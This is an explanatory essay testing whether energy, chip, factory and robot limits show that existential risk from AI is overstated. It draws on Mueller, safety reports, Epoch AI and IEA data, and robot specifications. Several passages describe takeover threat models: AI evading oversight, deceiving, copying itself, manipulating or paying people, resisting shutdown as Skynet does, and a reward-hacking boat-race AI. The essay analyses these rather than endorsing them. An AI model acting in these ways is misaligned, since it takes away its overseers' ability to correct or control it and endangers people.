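# Do physical limits rule out unkillable killer robots, and do they show that existential risk from AI is overstated?

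## What the argument says and how to split it into claims that can be tested

Supporters of the physical-limits argument hold that limits of energy, materials and manufacturing make a machine takeover implausible, and that warnings of existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) are therefore overstated. Their opponents answer that computing hardware is still improving, that factories have begun to mass-produce robots, and that an AI might not need robots.

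The picture behind the argument comes from James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels. Skynet, an AI that runs American defence computers, comes to see all people as a threat and sets out to exterminate them. Shmoop's study guide *The Terminator Mortality Quotes* quotes the film's descriptions of the Terminator, a robot assassin in human shape that "absolutely will not stop", and of the Hunter-Killers that roam the ruins, "Patrol machines built in automated factories". The image combines a robot that nobody can stop with an AI that controls the factories that make more. In the plot, however, Skynet does most of its killing with nuclear weapons, which in the second film it fires at Russia to provoke a counter-strike on the United States. The robots come afterwards to hunt the survivors, and Skynet also uses captured people as slaves.

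The image returned to the newspapers in September 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces the latest round of warnings to 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI behave as intended, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Lowry (2026), in *Will AI destroy humanity?*, replied that people who have seen the films are unlikely to give an AI custody of nuclear weapons. Steven Greenhut followed with a sceptical column, R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026). Franzen worries more about people who use AI to oppress and kill other people.

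### Terms

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, work through tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. It might create files, take actions on the web or hand work to other agents. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across all intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human minds at that work. Neither term implies a body, and a computer can act on the physical world only through an effector, any device that turns its signals into physical action, such as a motor, a robot arm or a weapon.

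The philosopher Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. He distinguished four classes:

- human extinction;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity;
- flawed realisation, in which it gets there in a form that is bad beyond repair;
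- subsequent ruination, in which it gets there with good prospects and later loses them for ever.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers any intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include machines. In the debate over AI, the term usually refers to risks to the future of human beings. In that sense, a permanent loss of control to AI is an existential catastrophe even if billions of people survive it.

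Extinction, the death of every human being, is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe. One reason to distinguish the two, which Greaves gives in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, is that humanity will die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe must lie in dying out early.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A rogue AI is a system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. Some experts think loss of control could lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Others think AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

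### Mueller's three fallacies

The fullest academic statement of the sceptical case is *Artificial General Intelligence*, published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in December 2025. Its author, Milton Mueller, is a professor of public policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology who has studied information technology policy for four decades. The Internet Governance Project, a research group he directs, announced an earlier white paper in May 2024. Mueller traces the fear of extinction by AI to three fallacies.

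One is the belief that a machine could have human-like general intelligence. Mueller objects that computer scientists cannot agree on what AGI would be. Some say it only has to match human intelligence and others expect it to exceed it, but both definitions depend on a notion of human intelligence that is itself unsettled. This matters little for the physical argument, since a machine could be dangerous whether or not anyone agrees on what to call its abilities.

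Another is anthropomorphism, the habit of crediting machines with human goals, desires and an instinct for self-preservation. Mueller's example, according to Georgia Tech's summary of the article, is a boat-racing video game in which an AI found that it could score more points by circling the course than by winning the race. He attributes this to a fault in the reward and adds that computer scientists can reprogram a machine that does something wrong. Researchers who worry about AI cite similar cases as evidence for their own view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this goal misspecification, meaning that the goal people give the system is an imperfect stand-in for the one they had in mind. The two sides agree about what happened in the game but disagree about whether people will always be able to correct such faults. Mueller also holds that AI does not act autonomously at present,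 because a person's prompt sets it going. That claim was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now. The Singapore document of August 2026 describes agents as systems that can act autonomously and treats them as a rapidly growing source of risk.

Mueller's physical argument is that scenarios of doom commit the fallacy of omnipotence, the assumption that superior calculating power would by itself bring unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions. A program in a data centre has no effectors of its own, so it cannot lift, build or shoot anything until it has robots or other machines. It needs energy, which somebody else generates and delivers. It also needs materials, from replacement chips to the metal for new machines, and the infrastructure that keeps all of this in repair. It would have to control social systems too, because firms, courts, markets and armies decide who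 gets energy and materials, and being good at calculation does not put anyone in charge of them. Mueller complains that scenarios of doom do not explain how the AI gets any of these things. A data centre on its own would need human help. He adds that physics limits how much a machine can compute, and that an AI buying up resources would drive up their prices.

Mueller is right to ask for a mechanism. Greater intelligence does not automatically bring greater power, and popular accounts of AI risk often move from one to the other in a single sentence. For example, *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, claims that a superintelligent AI with goals unlike ours would need only an internet connection, through which it might outsmart financial markets, out-invent researchers, manipulate leaders and develop new weapons. The article gives no costs, quantities or dates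 for any of these.

But the objection has two weaknesses. Catastrophe doesn't require omnipotence, since human beings have done enormous damage to one another without it. And the need for human help prevents a takeover only if people don't provide that help. According to the same article from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, a rich and superintelligent AI could pay or manipulate people into unknowingly doing its work even if robots were physically impossible. In the ordinary course of business, people may also give AI systems the means to act on the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlights AI systems that work with energy grids, financial systems or cloud computing, and the permissions that come with such work, such as starting payments or opening accounts.

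### Six claims

Mueller's article and the newspaper columns bundle together several statements which need different kinds of evidence. Taken apart, the argument has six.

1. Computing will hit a ceiling. Chips, electricity or physics itself will stop AI before it becomes capable enough to be dangerous.
2. No robot can be unkillable. Any machine has a finite store of energy and consists of materials that some weapon can break.
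3. Factories cannot build robots in sufficient numbers. A takeover by force would need far more machines than industry can supply.
4. AI cannot run without people. Human workers keep power stations, chip plants, mines and repair shops going, and an AI that lost them would soon stop.
5. People can switch it off. Someone can cut the power, delete the software or reprogram it before the harm becomes irreversible.
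6. Existential risk from AI is therefore overstated.

Only the last of these claims is about the size of the risk, and it does not follow from the other five as they stand. Proving that no robot is unkillable would not show whether an AI could be dangerous without using robots.

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, set out a general form of the inference in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, a 2017 article in Scientific American. He wrote that every doomsday scenario is a long sequence of if-then steps, and that the failure of any step prevents the apocalypse. He quoted the engineer Alan Winfield's sequence: people build an AI equal to a human being, it comes to understand fully how it works, it improves itself into a superintelligence, it starts to consume resources, and nobody manages to shut it down. Each added condition makes that particular sequence less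 likely, but the total risk comes from all the sequences that end in catastrophe. The failure of a step in one sequence prevents another only if the other depends on the same step.

The claims differ in how many routes to catastrophe they would block. Those about unkillable robots and robot numbers matter only if machines conquer people by force. A low enough ceiling on computing would block almost every route, and so would an off switch that always worked. Dependence on human labour falls in between. An AI that could plan ahead would have a strong reason not to kill the workers who kept it running, which counts heavily against deliberate extinction in the near term. It counts much less against a permanent loss of control, because people could go on working in a world they no longer governed, as Skynet's human slaves do in the Terminator films.

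A sceptic who argues from the limits of robots to the conclusion that existential risk is overstated must also claim that robots are the main route to catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers little support for that claim. It gives three conditions for loss of control: AI systems have the capabilities to undermine human control, they have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and people deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do damage. Its table of relevant capabilities includes deception, persuasion, evading oversight, acting autonomously and making copies of oneself, none of which requires a robot. Existential risk, in the wide sense, can therefore arise without robot armies. This does not settle how an AI that had escaped control would go on to kill everyone, a harder question that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have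 studied separately.

Lowry also argues that governments will keep AI away from nuclear weapons. He may be right, but his reason is human prudence, so evidence about batteries or factories can't support or refute his claim.

### Fundamental limits, engineering limits and delays

The sceptic also has to show that the limits will last. "AI cannot get the robots it needs" might mean that the laws of physics forbid such robots, that nobody can build them with present designs and factories, or that they will take a long time to arrive. Writers on both sides switch between these meanings.

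A fundamental limit is a ceiling set by the laws of physics, which no design can pass. It permanently rules out a route to catastrophe only if it lies below the level that route requires, so an argument from such a limit has to show both that the limit exists and that it is low enough. Physics certainly limits how much a machine of a given size can compute, as Mueller points out, but a limit far above human intelligence would not rule out a dangerous AI.

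Even a good argument from physics can contain a mistake, and Bostrom shows why this matters when the result is a very small probability. Write A for the event that the argument is sound and X for the catastrophe. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

Suppose, for illustration, that the argument implies a one-in-a-million chance of a robot takeover, that there is a 5% chance the argument has a hidden flaw, and that the risk would be 2% if it did. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 0.05 × 0.02, or one in a thousand, which is nearly all of the total risk and about a thousand times the contribution from the case where the argument is sound. A sceptic can lower the total by checking the argument, but can't just quote one in a million as the risk.

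An engineering limit is set by present designs, factories or costs, so it can change. People who take AI risk seriously grant that such limits exist. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is an interview with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and a second guest about "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI and machinery that could maintain themselves and multiply with no human labour. It includes the admission that today's humanoid robots come nowhere near people at handling objects. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force, which people judge using the many touch sensors in their hands. No law of physics forbids a robot hand as good as a human one, since human hands are themselves physical objects. This limit supports the conclusion that AI could not do without people's hands today, and how long that remains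 true depends on how fast robot hands improve.

Experts have mistaken engineering limits for permanent ones before. The Future of Life Institute recalls that Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. In 1956 Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge", and an American probe flew past Venus six years later. These cases show only that confident denials can be wrong. The institute also mentions fusion power plants and flying cars, which physics permits but which have taken longer than enthusiasts promised. Engineering limits may be overcome quickly or last for generations, and we can judge which is likely only from evidence about the particular technology.

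Whether a delay reduces the risk depends on what people do with the time. Greenhut's and Shermer's columns both have "yet" in their titles, which shows that they have a delay in mind. Shermer argues that AI has developed more slowly than people predicted, which leaves time to build in checks at every stage. The Future of Life Institute's article starts from much the same premise, that superhuman AI may be decades off, but draws the opposite practical lesson, because the safety problems may also take decades to solve. A delay also contradicts some estimates of the risk but not others. If a takeover needed machinery that could not exist for twenty years, Hubinger's figure of more than 10% would be too high, since it covers only the next ten years. Bostrom's definition of existential risk has no time limit, so a catastrophe in year twenty-five would count in full.

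### The dispute over the Terminator comparison

People who worry about AI disagree about whether the films help, and many want nothing to do with them. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, told the BBC in 2019 that the films do not fit how researchers build AI systems now or will build them in the foreseeable future, as Futurism reported. Bengio has since become one of the most prominent people warning of catastrophe from AI, so dismissing the films does not imply dismissing the risk. In BBC News' *Why Terminator*, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson said that she skips over Terminator stills in news stories as she would skip adverts. In a 2021 podcast, the journalist Kelsey Piper called the idea of robots developing a deep loathing for humanity ridiculous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on the subject, has complained of journalists who put the Terminator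 on every article.

skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks these critics have misremembered the film. Skynet attacks people because they try to shut it down and it treats them as a threat, not because it hates them. That is close to what the critics fear, which is an AI that removes people because they stand in the way of its goals. In skluug's reading, apart from the time travel, the film is roughly right in its basic story of a machine that is more powerful than humanity and does not share humanity's aims. Where the film differs from the real concern, it makes the danger look milder, since Skynet never does anything very clever and the humans get something like a fair fight.

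The writer also corrects a popular account of Paul Christiano's views. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described how AI systems might gain influence until people could no longer correct them. The journalist Dylan Matthews took "influence" to mean persuasion and concluded that disaster would not look like the Terminator. Christiano replied that he had meant influence over resources in general, and that control of the military was a central example.

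In a later post, *followup on terminator*, the same writer was less sure of the thesis and explained that Piper had provoked it by proposing the cigarette company Philip Morris as a better comparison. To the writer, a cigarette company seemed a poor comparison for a threat to humanity's existence.

Much of the quarrel is about how to talk to the public, but part of it bears on the physical-limits argument. The comparison skluug defends is about Skynet's motive and power, while the physical-limits argument is an objection to its equipment. A reader who accepts that the robots are fantasy still has to ask whether an AI with Skynet's motive would need them.

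## Whether chips and electricity limit how capable AI can become

The first of the six claims, that computing will hit a ceiling, would matter most if true, because even an AI that didn't need robots would need chips and electricity. Mueller supports the claim with limits from physics. Shortages of memory chips, grid connections and gas turbines give it more immediate support.

### The limits set by physics

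Mueller cites three limits, all of them accepted physics. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, must release a minimum amount of heat. A memory cell that might hold either value has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. That lowers the entropy of the cell, roughly its disorder, so by the second law of thermodynamics the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. The minimum heat is

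E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Hans-Joachim Bremermann derived his limit on processing speed in 1962 by combining Einstein's E = mc² with the quantum relation between energy and frequency. He concluded that a mass m can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where h is Planck's constant, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for one kilogram. Under Jacob Bekenstein's 1981 limit on storage, a sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is h divided by 2π. A kilogram of matter inside a sphere ten centimetres in radius could hold about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

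The limits on speed and storage are too high to matter in practice. The largest known AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts its computing power at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines this unit by how many 8-bit operations, such as multiplications of small numbers, an Nvidia H100 chip can do in a second. An H100 does at most about 2 × 10¹⁵, so Colossus 2 does at most about 3 × 10²¹. Even if each operation counts as processing a thousand bits, the entire site is more than 25 powers of ten below Bremermann's limit for a single kilogram. A model with ten trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, would take up about 8 × 10¹³ bits at 8 bits each. That is 28 powers of ten below the storage limit for the ten-centimetre sphere.

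Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is nearer. The computing hardware at Colossus 2 can draw 1,246 megawatts (MW). At full speed, it uses about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or 150 million times that limit. But this ratio exaggerates the room for improvement, because one operation erases many bits. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and adding the product to a running total takes several hundred logic gates, and an ordinary gate, which turns two input bits into one output bit, erases about one bit each time it works. If each operation erases roughly 1,000 bits, today's best hardware uses about 150,000 times the theoretical minimum energy.

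The distance is even greater in ordinary use. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours and performs roughly 100 trillion calculations to answer a 100-word message. That is 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per calculation, about fifty times the figure for Colossus 2 at full speed. The estimate includes cooling and a share of the energy used to develop the model, and chips rarely run at full speed.

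Ordinary chips can't run at Landauer's minimum energy, because random thermal motion would flip their bits. If reliable switching takes 100 times that minimum, the room for improvement shrinks from 150,000-fold to about 1,500-fold. Computing power per watt at the largest sites has recently grown by roughly 40% a year, and at that rate a 1,500-fold gain would take about twenty years. This limit could therefore start to constrain ordinary chip designs around the middle of the century. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer that can run its steps backwards doesn't need to erase bits, though reversible hardware is still experimental.

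The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence at that power breaks no physical law. Colossus 2 can draw as much power as 62 million brains. This doesn't prove that engineers can match the brain in silicon, or show when they might. There is also no reason to think the brain is the upper limit of intelligence. It has to fit inside a skull and run on energy from food, and its signals travel at about 100 metres a second at most, while signals in a data centre travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

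Physical limits do rule out unlimited calculation. Bremermann calculated that a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process no more than about 10⁹³ bits. There are about 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess, so no machine will ever master chess by examining them all. Yet a chess program on a phone beats every human player, because it only has to search better than its opponent. Mueller's limits are a good argument against the idea of an omnipotent AI, but it is a mistake to infer from them that computation can't grow far beyond today's level. A training run of 10²⁹ operations would be about a thousand times larger than recent ones, and at Landauer's minimum it would need about 80 megawatt-hours, which Colossus 2 can draw in four minutes.

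### How fast computing is growing

If physics leaves that much room, the limit has to come from industry. The latest figures for the build-out come mostly from Epoch AI, including its dashboard *Trends in AI* and the dated findings in its *AI data centers*. The electricity figures come from *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body.

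| Quantity | Latest level | Growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | – | 2.5× a year since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Computation used to train leading language models | about 10²⁶ operations | 5× a year since 2020 | Epoch AI, Ostrovsky |
| Computing power of the largest site | 1.475 million H100-equivalents | doubling every 7 months since August 2024 | Epoch AI, Epoch AI |
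| Power capacity of the largest site's computing hardware | 1,246 MW | doubling every 10 months since mid-2024 | Epoch AI, Epoch AI |
| Electricity used by all data centres | 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 | 17% in 2025; 50% for AI-focused sites | IEA |

Epoch AI estimates that the total stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. New capacity grew faster in 2023, at about 6× a year, and Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024. These signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

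The figures for single sites are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI reports in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that a power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Estimates of total electricity use also vary. Our World in Data compares the IEA's 485 TWh for 2025 with the Energy Institute's 788 TWh, which includes cryptocurrency mining.

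### What holds the build-out back

Memory is one bottleneck. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data quickly enough to keep it busy. A shortage developed over the winter of 2025–26, and the IEA expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Capacity for making advanced chips has also tightened. But the shortage is relative to enormous demand. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million AI agents at once with leading models, or billions with efficient open ones.

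Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly. Data centres' power demand is growing by 19% a year and the grid by 2%, according to figures from the insurance broker Howden reported in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026). Companies can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years, according to Epoch AI, but new transmission lines and grid connections can take longer than developers are willing to wait. *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the same mismatch.

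Many American developers have responded by planning gas-fired power stations on their own sites. The IEA found through satellite tracking that only about a fifth of these projects had begun clearing land or building. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, which has strained the few manufacturers, and transformers are also scarce. On-site plants also need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand, because they have no grid to fall back on and the demand is erratic. It can swing by more than half of a site's rated capacity within a second, so operators are adding large batteries. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is a faster way to power data centres at scale.

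Heat is another constraint. Less than half of the power an AI data centre uses goes to the chips, and Ostrovsky attributes a significant share of the rest to cooling. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects it to quadruple again by 2027. A rack the size of a large refrigerator could then draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Operators already pump liquid through metal plates to carry the heat away. Heat makes data centres more expensive and complicated, but it has not stopped them from growing.

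Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, found that local opposition and shortages of skilled workers also threatened data center projects, even well-known ones backed by large technology companies.

Financing could also limit AI development. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, more than the world invested in oil and gas production, and the IEA expected their spending to rise another 75% in 2026. In August, Epoch AI judged from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But the spending now exceeds what the companies can fund from their own balance sheets, so a loss of investor confidence could halt construction faster than any shortage of electrical transformers.

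These are all engineering limits. Manufacturers can build more memory plants and turbine factories, and utilities can build more power lines, but most of that takes years.

### Whether the bottlenecks will bind

AI companies have arguably found a way past each obstacle so far, and Ostrovsky thinks American power supply will probably keep up. American electricity generation has hardly grown for decades, but neither has demand, so this is weak evidence that supply can't grow. Electricity is also cheap compared with the hardware. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put that data centre's capital cost at $35.8 billion in August 2026, when its computing hardware could draw 946 MW. At an illustrative price of ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running that hardware at full power for a year would cost about $0.8 billion. A company that can afford the chips can therefore pay well over the usual rate to get power sooner.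 SpaceXAI's predecessor xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days, and for Colossus 2 it installed turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

The existing grid may also have spare capacity, because it has to be large enough for a few hours of peak demand each year. Ostrovsky reports that the American grid could free up 76 gigawatts (GW) if data centres could cut their annual consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down during those hours. That is more than twice the 30 GW that Epoch AI estimates would be needed to run all the AI chips sold as of 2025. Doing this would be technically difficult, and Ostrovsky notes that data centres would already be doing it if it were easy.

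The other reading starts from the rising cost of each doubling in power. At Colossus 2's cost of roughly $38 million per megawatt, going from one gigawatt to two costs $38 billion, while going from eight to sixteen costs about $300 billion. The power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year, and Ostrovsky calculates that it could reach 10 GW by the end of the decade. The largest American power plant generates about 7 GW, so a company would probably have to train one model across several data centres linked by fibre-optic cable.

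AI's power demand cannot double every year for long. Starting from 30 GW, seven doublings would bring it to about 3,800 GW, more than the IEA projects all the world's power stations will produce on average in 2030.

Known construction plans point to slower growth in the largest sites. The biggest that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every ten months from its present level, it would exceed 4,000 MW by then. Epoch AI counts a planned site only after construction has started, so a larger one could still appear, but a gigawatt-scale site takes two years to build, which leaves little time to complete one by that date.

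Two forecasts for 2030 show how much depends on the bottlenecks. Ostrovsky writes that AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 GW if present trends continue. Sites typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, so this would mean roughly 525 to 700 TWh a year. The IEA's central projection is 950 TWh for all the world's data centres combined, including those not used for AI. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, since the IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused sites only to triple between 2025 and 2030. It thinks bottlenecks have made the more aggressive scenarios less likely in the near term. The IEA's growth projection for 2025 proved about right, which counts in its favour. But it also sees a chance of faster growth after 2030, once investment has relieved the shortages. Even the more cautious forecast therefore describes a delay followed by further growth,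 which gives little support to a sceptical argument that depends on a lasting limit.

### Getting more from the same hardware

A limit on hardware limits capability only if the computation needed for a given task stays the same, and it has been falling fast. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. According to the IEA, the electricity used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Better chips explain only a small part of these declines, since chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Most of the rest comes from smaller models that match older large ones, and from software that makes better use of each chip. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew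 2.6-fold.

Epoch AI finds that the cost of training leading models, as distinct from the cost of matching last year's, is rising 3.5-fold a year. A hardware shortage would also slow improvements in software, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. AI companies use many times as much computing power on experiments as on the final training run of a model.

AI's abilities can grow rapidly even when hardware grows more slowly. In a 2025 podcast, researchers at Epoch AI expected the computation used for training to grow 2.5× to 3× a year, down from 5×, because data centres were taking longer to build and training runs could not get much longer. They still expected a run of 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which would take Colossus 2 about thirteen months at full rated speed. One of the researchers also thought it feasible that AI could write all computer code by the end of the decade.

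If all construction stopped tomorrow, the chips already installed would keep working for several years, and better software would let them do more. A limit on computing would then protect people only if no software that could run on those chips were dangerous.

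## Whether one robot could be made unkillable

The second of the six claims is that no robot can be unkillable, because any machine has a finite store of energy and some weapon can break it. The Terminator is a convenient test case because the films describe its design in some detail. It has an armoured chassis of "hyperalloy", withstands pistol and shotgun fire, and keeps going after losing limbs. In the second film it says that its power cell will last 120 years. Even so, in the first film a pipe bomb blows off its legs, and Sarah Connor kills it by crushing what remains in a hydraulic press.

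"Unkillable" might mean that no weapon could destroy the robot, or only that the people facing it would not have a weapon that could. A tank is already unkillable in the weaker sense to someone with a rifle. It is harder to say whether a human-sized machine that can go where people go could also be unkillable in that sense.

### Three humanoids of 2026

Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) describes a humanoid robot for factories and warehouses. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells the H2, and the American company Figure makes the Figure 03, which it is now moving into homes. The specifications below are the manufacturers' own, and the Figure 03's battery capacity comes from Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*. Average power is battery capacity divided by running time.

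| | Atlas | H2 | Figure 03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.9 m | 1.82 m | 1.73 m |
| Weight | 90 kg | about 70 kg | 61 kg |
| Battery capacity | not given | 0.972 kWh | 2.3 kWh |
| Running time | 4 hours; 2 with heavy lifting | about 3 hours | 5 hours |
| Average power | – | about 320 W | 460 W |
| Payload | 30 kg sustained, 50 kg briefly | arm: 7 kg rated, 15 kg peak | 20 kg |

At its listed speed of 1.2 metres a second, a Figure 03 could walk about 22 km on one charge, so it could go at most 11 km from its charger and still get back. Atlas walks to a charging station and swaps its own battery in three minutes. Since a battery recharges in an hour and a half, one spare is enough to keep an Atlas working around the clock. But if somebody cuts the power to the station, the robot stops within hours.

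### Power for 120 years

Suppose the film's machine draws 1 kilowatt on average, two to three times as much as the H2 or the Figure 03, because it has to run, fight and carry armour. Over 120 years, or 1.05 million hours, it would use about 1.05 gigawatt-hours. Good lithium-ion cells store roughly 250 watt-hours per kilogram, so the battery would weigh about 4,200 tonnes. Complete battery packs store less per kilogram because the casing and electronics add weight. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* lists a 564 watt-hour battery weighing 5.2 kg for the company's robot dog, which works out to 108 watt-hours per kilogram. At that density, the machine's battery would weigh nearly 10,000 tonnes.

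Reducing the machine's power use doesn't help much. A 30 kg battery storing 250 watt-hours per kilogram could run it for 120 years only if it drew no more than 7 milliwatts on average, less than a small indicator light uses.

Better chemical fuels would not store enough energy either. The Terminator in the third film runs on hydrogen fuel cells, and hydrogen releases more energy per kilogram than any other fuel that burns in air, about 33 kilowatt-hours. Even with no losses, the machine would need 32 tonnes of it to run for 120 years. Chemical energy comes from rearranging the outer electrons of atoms, which yields only a few electronvolts per atom. This is a fundamental limit, so no future battery or fuel tank that a humanoid could carry will run it that long.

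Nuclear reactions release millions of times more energy per atom than chemical reactions. At 25% efficiency, splitting less than 200 grams of uranium-235 would power the machine for its whole life. The difficulty is extracting that energy with equipment a robot could carry.

The simplest nuclear source is plutonium-238, which heats itself through radioactive decay. NASA's *Multi-Mission Radioisotope Thermoelectric Generator (MMRTG)* (2020) describes the generator that powers the Mars rovers Curiosity and Perseverance. It weighs 45 kg, contains 4.8 kg of plutonium dioxide and has no moving parts. It turns 2,000 watts of heat into 110 watts of electricity using thermocouples, pairs of materials that produce a voltage when one end is hotter than the other. Nine of them would supply about 1 kilowatt, weigh roughly 400 kg and give off 18 kilowatts of heat, whether the robot was working or standing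 still.

Their output would also fade. NASA estimates that a generator will produce 72 watts after 17 years, and if the decline continued at that rate, all nine together would produce about 50 watts after 120 years. Fuel decay accounts for only part of this, because plutonium-238 has a half-life of 88 years and would still give 39% of its original heat after 120 years. The thermocouples also age and work less efficiently as the fuel cools.

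A robot powered by uranium fission would need to carry a reactor. *Kilopower Reactor Development and Testing* (Gibson and Poston, 2018) gives a mass of 400 kg for a 1-kilowatt spacecraft reactor, including its shielding and radiator, and 1,500 kg for a 10-kilowatt version for the surface of a planet. A ground prototype called KRUSTY ran successfully in Nevada in March 2018. The small version can't shrink much further, because a chain reaction of this type needs tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium however little power the robot uses. *KRUSTY Reactor Design* (2020) lists the other essential parts: heat pipes to carry the heat away, a reflector that sends escaping neutrons back into the fuel, a control rod and a shield. A robot would need the shield because radiation damages electronics.

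These power sources are hard to destroy. When the operators in Nevada stopped nearly all the cooling, the reactor core warmed and expanded, more neutrons leaked out, and the reaction slowed by itself. After a failed launch in 1968, NASA recovered a plutonium generator from the ocean floor and reused its fuel on a later mission. But the reactor can run only with its reflector intact, so a hit that broke the reflector would shut it down.

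Both nuclear sources weigh at least four times as much as any of the three humanoids, so they suit a vehicle but not a human-sized machine. This is an engineering limit. In the KRUSTY test, the small piston engines that generated electricity were over 35% efficient, compared with 6% for NASA's thermocouples. At that efficiency, about 18 kg of plutonium dioxide could still deliver 1 kilowatt after 120 years. A power cell like the Terminator's is therefore physically possible, but nobody has built anything close to it.

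A robot that can recharge doesn't need to carry all the energy it will use. At 1 kilowatt it would use 24 kilowatt-hours a day, and a million such robots would draw 1 gigawatt, less than the computing hardware at Colossus 2 can draw today. Limits on stored energy are therefore a serious problem for a lone robot cut off from supply, but only a minor one if many robots are connected to a working grid.

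### Armour and heat

A humanoid of Atlas's size has a surface of about 2 square metres. Steel weighs 7,850 kg per cubic metre, so every millimetre of armour over the whole body adds almost 16 kg. Atlas's sustained payload of 30 kg would pay for just under 2 mm. Armour-piercing bullets from a 12.7 mm heavy machine gun can go through roughly 20 mm of hard steel at close range. If 25 mm is enough to stop them, the armour weighs

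2 m² × 0.025 m × 7,850 kg/m³ ≈ 390 kg.

That is thirteen times the robot's payload and more than four times its weight. The 25 mm figure is rough, but armour half as thick would still weigh nearly 200 kg. Ceramic armour might also halve the weight, but it would still be too heavy for the robot to carry.

A designer could armour just the battery and the computer. A steel box around them with a surface area of 0.2 square metres would weigh 39 kg, and a ceramic one might be light enough for Atlas to carry. But the legs would remain exposed, and a robot that has lost a leg may be unable to fight even if its computer still works.

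Protecting a robot against lighter weapons is much easier. The soft armour that police officers wear weighs roughly 5 kg per square metre, so covering the whole robot would add about 10 kg. Robots also don't bleed or go into shock, and a bullet through a plastic panel may hit nothing important. A humanoid that keeps walking under pistol fire, as the Terminator does, looks feasible with present materials.

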